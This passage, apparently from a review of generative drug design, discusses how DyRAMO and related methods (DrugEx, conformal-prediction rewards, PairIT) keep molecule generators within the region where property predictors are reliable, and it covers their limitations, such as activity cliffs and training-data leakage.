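When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, DyRAMO still generated one of them, gefitinib. This is encouraging, but gefitinib could earn a reward only because similar molecules remained in the data. ChemTSv2's network had also been trained on 224,153 molecules from a public database, which may have included gefitinib or similar molecules. In another test, the researchers removed 777 molecules that resembled compounds in more than one training set, and DyRAMO rediscovered some that had measured pIC₅₀ values of about 7 to 8. The researchers did not test any new designs in a laboratory.

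### How this differs from limiting the score

Unlike a ceiling or a sigmoid, DyRAMO can reward one molecule and reject another with the same predicted score if only the first resembles the training data. It also rejects an unfamiliar molecule even if the generator rarely proposes it, whereas a KL penalty is very small for rare outputs. The method of Dai and colleagues, which penalised unlikely tokens, also relied on familiarity.

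The method does not help if the predictor is wrong about molecules similar to those already tested. Yoshizawa and colleagues point to activity cliffs, where a small change in structure greatly changes a molecule's effect. The predictor can therefore overrate a molecule that passes every similarity threshold and receives the full reward. The thresholds also exclude good molecules that are unlike anything already tested. When the number of properties rose to 13, most of the selected thresholds were low, so the method offered less protection.

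A pass-or-fail reward for staying in the region where the property predictor is reliable can be difficult to learn from, because a molecule just outside the region earns no more than one far from it. *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design* used such a reward to train DrugEx. More than 40% of the molecules DrugEx generated were inside the region, but in some scenarios the share did not rise during training. The paper suggests basing the reward on a molecule's distance from the region instead.

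*Confidence is the key* (2026) compared hard and soft rewards for designing small proteins that cross membranes. Both rewards used conformal prediction, which attaches a measure of confidence to each prediction. The soft reward, which gave partial credit, produced the most molecules that the model confidently predicted would cross, but the fewest unique valid molecules overall. A hard limit can still work if it is loose enough. In *PairIT*, rejecting molecules whose similarity to the starting molecule was below 0.2 worked about as well as a gradual penalty.
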